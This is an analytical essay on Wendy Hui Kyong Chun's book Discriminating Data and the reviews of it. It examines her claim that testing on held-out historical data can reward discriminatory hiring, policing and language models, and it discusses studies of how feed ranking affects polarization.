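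In The Good Robot's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on Facebook ‘Friendship’ and Predicting the Future* (2022), Chun objects to the common view of collaboration as adding ethics or the humanities to technology from outside. She argues that technology already contains ideas from social science and the humanities, and that some of the trouble comes from automating the bad ones. Homophily is her usual example. She told Leeker that network scientists tend to favour sociological theories that are easy to model. Furiasse puts more trust in her own field and ends her review by calling for greater investment in the digital humanities, especially in ethics. The two positions are compatible, but Chun's implies that humanities scholars' own concepts can do harm, which Furiasse does not address.

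Chun thinks the best collaborations start from a problem that everyone involved cares about and nobody can solve alone. At Brown University, where she used to teach, a biostatistician working on AIDS told her about being able to show almost any correlation without knowing what was true. Chun answered that even a true finding may not move anyone to act, and the two agreed to work on that problem.

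Her institute's research on misinformation follows the same principle. In The New Inquiry's *Reimagining Networks*, she says that some politicians seem more authentic the more they lie, so correcting them may not reduce their appeal. Her group therefore works with theatre and performance scholars, who have studied what makes a performance seem authentic. One project uses definitions of authenticity from the humanities to code news articles, then compares how authentic each article seems with how accurate it is. The researchers could then test whether the two diverge, which they could not settle by debating what "authenticity" means.

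Chun would also like universities to teach this way. She suggested to Bailey that a statistician, a social scientist and someone who works on psychoanalysis could teach a course on correlation together, to examine what the concept "both opens up and closes down". Her own institute concentrates on research and doesn't offer such courses. A statistician in the same classroom could challenge her account of correlation directly.

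### How readable the book is

Only Wohl complains about the writing, and mildly. Chun doesn't assume expert readers, and the hand-drawn diagrams help. But Wohl warns that the explanations can become "tedious at points" for people who already know the main concepts, and that some parts may seem too specific and others too simplistic. Wohl calls the book essential but advises against starting with it, because it covers so many topics in such detail.

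This criticism is only partly about density, since a tedious book explains too much rather than too little, and Wohl's main complaint is that the level keeps changing. The remarks about range and detail come closer to a charge of density, but Wohl never calls the prose obscure, and no other reviewer does so outright. Beer finds the book "vibrant" and engaging, and Galloway credits Chun with "rhetorical flair", although he also mentions "a number of divergent polemics". Furiasse doesn't comment on the style, and the abstract of Hayles's essay doesn't criticize it. All of these reviewers are academics used to reading theory, so the lack of complaints about obscurity is weak evidence of how easily a newcomer could read the book.

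The unevenness probably comes from the method. In her discussion of proxies, Chun uses principal component analysis, a technique for summarising many measurements with a few new ones, and calls a proxy a "pharmakon", the philosopher Jacques Derrida's word for something that is both remedy and poison. Few readers will know both terms, so a statistician may find the mathematics too simple and the philosophy too specialised, while a literary scholar may find the reverse.

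Chun is also fond of slogans. One of the eight observations in her coda is that big data is "the bastard child of psychoanalysis and eugenics". She explained this plainly to the Cogut Institute. Enthusiasts for big data claim that people's actions reveal desires their words conceal, and psychoanalysts likewise look for hidden meanings behind what they observe. The reference to eugenics is to the origins of correlation. This explanation makes the comparison easy to follow and to dispute, but readers who turn straight to the coda won't find it there.

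## Current machine learning and the proposed remedies

Chun's most technical claim is about how developers decide whether a model works. They train it on one part of their records, then test it on held-out data, the examples they kept back. This is sensible because a large model can memorise its training examples, and only unfamiliar ones show whether it has found a more general pattern. But both sets come from the same past, so Chun thinks a model trained on unjust records must repeat the injustice to count as correct.

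In a lecture at SFU shortly before the book came out, Chun said that for machine learning "truth equals consistency, therefore the future equals the past", according to Kayla Hilstob's summary for the university.

### How a test can reward discrimination

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on old applications and its managers' decisions about them, and holds back 200 applications for testing. Of these, 100 are from men and 100 are from women, and 50 in each group are qualified. The managers hired all 50 qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women. The 20 qualified women they turned down had all attended women's colleges.

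One model has learned to reject graduates of women's colleges. It matches the managers' decisions in all 200 cases, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. Another model selects every qualified applicant. It differs from the managers' decisions on the 20 qualified women they rejected, so its accuracy is only 90 per cent. A developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the first model, and collecting more records of the same kind won't change that.

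In 2018 Reuters reported a similar case at Amazon, which had abandoned an experimental recruiting program after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained the program on ten years of applications, most of them from men.

Police data have a further problem, because they record only the offences officers find. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 drug offences each. Officers patrol the first twice as heavily and record 40 offences there, against 20 in the second. A model trained on these figures predicts the same numbers for the following year, and it will be right if the patrols stay the same. If the department instead moves more officers to the first neighbourhood, they will record more offences there, and the next model will rate it as even more dangerous.

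Chun is therefore right that a high score on held-out data can hide discrimination. But developers can use the same records to check for it, as one of her own examples shows. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica compared the program's scores with what happened over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9 per cent of the black ones as higher risk, but only 23.5 per cent of the white ones. The reporters found this gap by checking the scores against past records and counting the errors separately for each race.

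COMPAS does not use race as an input, and Chun's criticism depends on that. In Hilstob's account she argues that if a program "can't see race, it can't see racism". (A report on a later talk, Communitech's *How to build more trust into data technology*, has this backwards and lists race among the program's predictors.)

A company could also change what counts as a right answer, for example by training the model on employees' later performance instead of the managers' decisions. This would only partly help, because the 20 rejected women never worked there and the company has no record of their performance.

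### What carries over to language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, start out much as Chun describes. Developers first train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, then test the predictions on text they held back. The usual score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next, so lower scores are better.

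Suppose that in this text, sentences about a nurse continue with "she" nine times out of ten and with "he" once. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.33. A model that treats them as equally likely scores about 0.69, which is worse. As in the hiring example, the model that copies the imbalance gets the better score.

Developers then train the model further, often by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This makes the model depend less on old text, because raters can reject stereotypes that were common in it. But the ratings are also records of human judgement. If raters consistently prefer confident answers in standard English, the model will learn that preference too, and testing it on held-out ratings from the same people won't reveal the problem.

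Chun's argument applies least to training on tasks with checkable answers. A computer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, or check each step of a formal proof. The model can then succeed with an answer that nobody has written before, so its success doesn't depend on reproducing past data.

This difference also matters for Clayton, who in July 2024 called most machine-learning models "sophisticated correlation engines". He granted that they could match or beat people at image recognition, Go and chess. But he wrote that an AI that did not understand causality could never be useful for tasks outside its training conditions, such as solving "novel logic puzzles".

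Mathematical results from 2026 have made Clayton's remark out of date. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model had no earlier disproof to copy. If one replies that it must have acquired some understanding of causes, then "correlation engine" is no longer a good description of it.

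Chun's claim about discrimination still holds, because it never depended on models being weak. Developers can check a proof without relying on what mathematicians used to believe, but they have no comparable check on whether someone deserves a job, so they use people's past judgements instead. A model that can find a new proof could therefore still mark down a good applicant.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models treat job applicants unequally. They had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, and randomly varied the race and gender that each CV suggested. Women received higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, while black men received lower ones. The authors estimate that, at a given cut-off, these biases could change an applicant's chance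 of being hired by one to three percentage points.

The study bears on both halves of Chun's claim, though it was not about her book. The lower scores for black men support her view that programs can discriminate without anyone instructing them to. The higher scores for women are harder to explain as a simple repetition of the past, since employers have more often favoured men. Later training may have overcorrected for one bias and missed another, though the experiment can't establish that. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for the models employers use now.

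### Whether polarization is the goal

Communitech quotes Chun as saying of recommender systems that "polarization is the goal, not an error". She might mean that companies want their users divided, or that they want something else, such as clicks, and that dividing users is an effective way to get it. The second reading fits her account of outrage and profit better. Two studies from 2025 support it, though neither set out to test her book.

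Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people with what they would have seen if the newest posts had come first. Users judged that 62 per cent of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the time-ordered feed. For hostility towards the other political side, the figures were 46 and 38 per cent. Yet users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Twitter had designed the algorithm to predict engagement, such as likes and replies, and hostile posts apparently did well by that measure.

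The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. Chun treats like-minded groups and angry groups as products of the same process, so a feed that became both calmer and more uniform would not fit her account easily.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on whether ranking changes what people feel. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, the researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting users of X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved these up for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt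 warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. The change was about two points on a 100-point scale.

This is a small effect over a short period on one platform, but it shows that ranking can cause some polarization and that a different ranking can reduce it. The systems were doing what their designers asked, so polarization is not a malfunction, but feed ranking doesn't have to produce it.

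### The five-step programme and climate models

Chun proposes a five-step programme for dealing with discriminatory data. In Hilstob's summary, the steps are roughly these:

1. Expose how ignoring differences such as race makes discrimination worse.
2. Question the default assumptions behind algorithms and data structures.
3. Work out what kind of future a model's predictions help to create, and when and why they succeed.
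4. Use existing AI systems to diagnose inequality.
5. Devise different algorithms and different ways to verify them.

The first three are forms of criticism that the book practises throughout. The fourth is more unusual because it makes use of a model that discriminates. Chun says that COMPAS "showed that racial bias is institutional". Similarly, because the imaginary hiring model copies the managers' decisions, it could reveal a bias against women's colleges that they might sincerely deny. The company could then retrain the managers and discard the model.

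Chun's main example of a better way to use predictions comes from climate science, which she had earlier presented as a challenge for the humanities in *On Hypo-Real Models or Global Climate Change*. Climate scientists forecast dangerous warming partly so that people will act to prevent it. If governments cut emissions and the warming never comes, the forecast will still have served its purpose. Chun wants people to treat predictions of discrimination the same way, as warnings about where present habits lead. Wohl applies this to employment and says we should use models to improve hiring today rather than to determine the future in advance.

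Chun also uses climate science to defend proxies, which she criticizes elsewhere. In *On Patterns and Proxies*, she discusses the "hockey stick" graph that Michael Mann and two colleagues published in 1999. It reconstructs past temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, which scientists have to use because there are no thermometer readings from the Middle Ages. The graph makes no predictions, yet Mann received death threats over it. Wohl takes Chun's point to be that proxies are neither innocent nor guilty, but dangerous when people use them without question.

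The comparison has limits. Climate scientists also test their models against past records, so testing on the past can't be the whole problem with machine learning. A more important difference is that climate models include physical causes, so scientists can lower the emissions in a model and calculate what should follow. A hiring model built from correlations can show that the company rejects graduates of women's colleges, but not whether anonymous applications or different interviewers would stop it. Clayton points out that a correlation can help predict a missing value while conditions stay the same, but that deciding how to intervene requires assumptions about causes. Chun's warning system would also need such assumptions.

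The fifth step responds most directly to the held-out data argument, because it is a call for new ways to verify a model. In Hilstob's summary, Chun wants to replace homophily and sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of feelings and opinions, which she traces to research in the camps where the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Hilstob does not describe a replacement for either. In a modest version of the fifth step, the company could ask an independent panel to judge a sample of old applications with the names and colleges removed, and test its model against the panel's decisions instead of the managers'.

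### What reviewers make of the remedies

Galloway finds the two alternatives that Chun takes from other writers appealing, but calls them "a slim offering covering a few pages". One is Ariella Azoulay's "potential history", an account of worlds that might have developed differently and still persist. The other is Saidiya Hartman's "critical fabulation", a way of imagining lives that the archives left out. Galloway's complaint about length applies to these two ideas, not to the whole five-step programme. It is still reasonable, because engineers can't learn from either idea what to do differently. At most, the ideas could help someone notice who is missing from a dataset.

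Wohl instead thinks Chun's route to liberation is to understand and resist the ideologies on which the technology was founded, not to fix the technology itself. She quotes Chun as saying that democracy needs no "call for 'new' technologies" but a resolution to live freely, in difference. This is hard to reconcile with the fifth step, which is plainly a call for new algorithms. When asked at the SFU lecture whether a better internet was possible, Chun replied, "We can have a better world, and then a better internet!", which suggests that she would put social change before new technology.

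That order could excuse a lot of delay. A company can stop its hiring program from marking down women's colleges this year, without waiting for society to improve. But a corrected program would do little for women whose managers mistreat them once they are hired.

Furiasse asks who would make companies take any of these steps. She suggests that board members and executives might examine the assumptions behind their data more carefully if they were morally responsible for the results. Her argument draws on Hannah Arendt's account of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who said he had only followed orders. Furiasse implies that "following the data" is no better an excuse. Arendt quoted the court's judgment that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who uses the fatal weapon.

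The analogy is extreme, but the problem is real. If the hiring model rejects someone unfairly, the recruiter can blame the program, its developer can blame the managers' records, and the managers may have left. Making an executive answerable would stop people from passing on the blame. Furiasse admits that we might not know what such a moral system looks like in practice, and she doesn't say whether it would involve fines, lawsuits or only blame. Without some penalty, executives who don't already care seem to have little reason to change their behaviour.

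Chun's practical advice tends to start with junior employees. At the event where she spoke about polarization, someone asked what a student intern should do on seeing something wrong. Communitech reports that she recalled her internship at a modem maker in Ottawa, where someone taught her a misogynistic memory aid for assembling the product and she said nothing. She told new employees never to ignore such things, though they might need time or a mentor before they could respond. This advice is humane, but interns can rarely stop a product, which is a good reason to want Furiasse's proposal as well.

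Hayles offers a way to accept remedies that differ so much in scope. According to her essay's abstract, some of her seven "approximations" reveal the limitations of others, but they clash because their frameworks differ in scope, and all of them are useful. Her first, eliminating bias, fits the developer who corrects a hiring program. Her last, rethinking how humans and computational media live together, could lead someone to ask whether a program should judge applicants at all. A company that finds both approaches useful still has to choose what to do first.

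### Chun's later statements

Searches up to December 2026 found no direct reply by Chun to any of the five reviews. The closest is her response to two readers at the University of Waterloo, in a discussion that Dixit's *Event Recap* (2023) dates to February 2022. Brianna Wiens, a communication researcher, and Queenie Wu, an engineering student, opened with remarks on the book. Wu worried that recommender systems can change how people's identities develop and that some users can game them. Chun answered with her argument about polarization and added that a program that only repeats the past is "not learning". But both speakers were sympathetic, and the discussion took place before three of the five reviews came out. In September 2022, Chun also discussed the book with two other respondents at an event announced in materialculture.nl's *Discriminating Data & the New Politics of Recognition*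 (2022).

Since then Chun has turned to generative AI, mainly in a lecture about large language models and the "returns of critical theory". She gave versions of it in Denmark in June 2025, in Virginia that October and in Germany in July 2026. The lecture starts from the objection to "adding" ethics that she had already made in interviews. VCU Humanities Center's *Humanities and AI* (2025) gives a sharper reason for this objection, that the idea of adding ethics can let technology companies absolve themselves of responsibility. Her argument here is close to Furiasse's, although nothing suggests that she had the review in mind.

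The lecture adds a comparison between critical theory and language processing. In the version announced in aicentre.dk's *LLMs and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2025), Chun points to ideas the two fields share, including "the notion that value stems from difference". This probably refers to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its value from its contrasts with other words. Language models represent words in a loosely similar way, as positions relative to one another. Chun thinks such similarities can help explain the limitations of generative AI and why its insights give critical theorists déjà vu. By July 2026, according to Leuphana University's *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2026), she was presenting the humanities and social sciences as important for understanding how these models work.

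The comparison may well be illuminating, but it concerns how models represent meaning, while Chun's held-out data argument is about how developers decide that a model is right. The searches found no publication in which she revises that argument to account for human ratings or checkable tasks.

Chun's institute now houses a project that trains its own models. SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026) describes work led by two Indigenous scientists, Caroline and Michael Running Wolf, with four communities in Canada, the United States and Brazil. Community members and language experts lead the design of a curriculum, and the community then selects recordings and matching text for training speech recognition. Caroline Running Wolf says that some Indigenous communities in Canada have only five speakers of their language left, and transcribing an hour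 of audio by hand can take up to 40 hours. The four communities need a model that faithfully repeats the past, and they choose which parts of that past it learns from.
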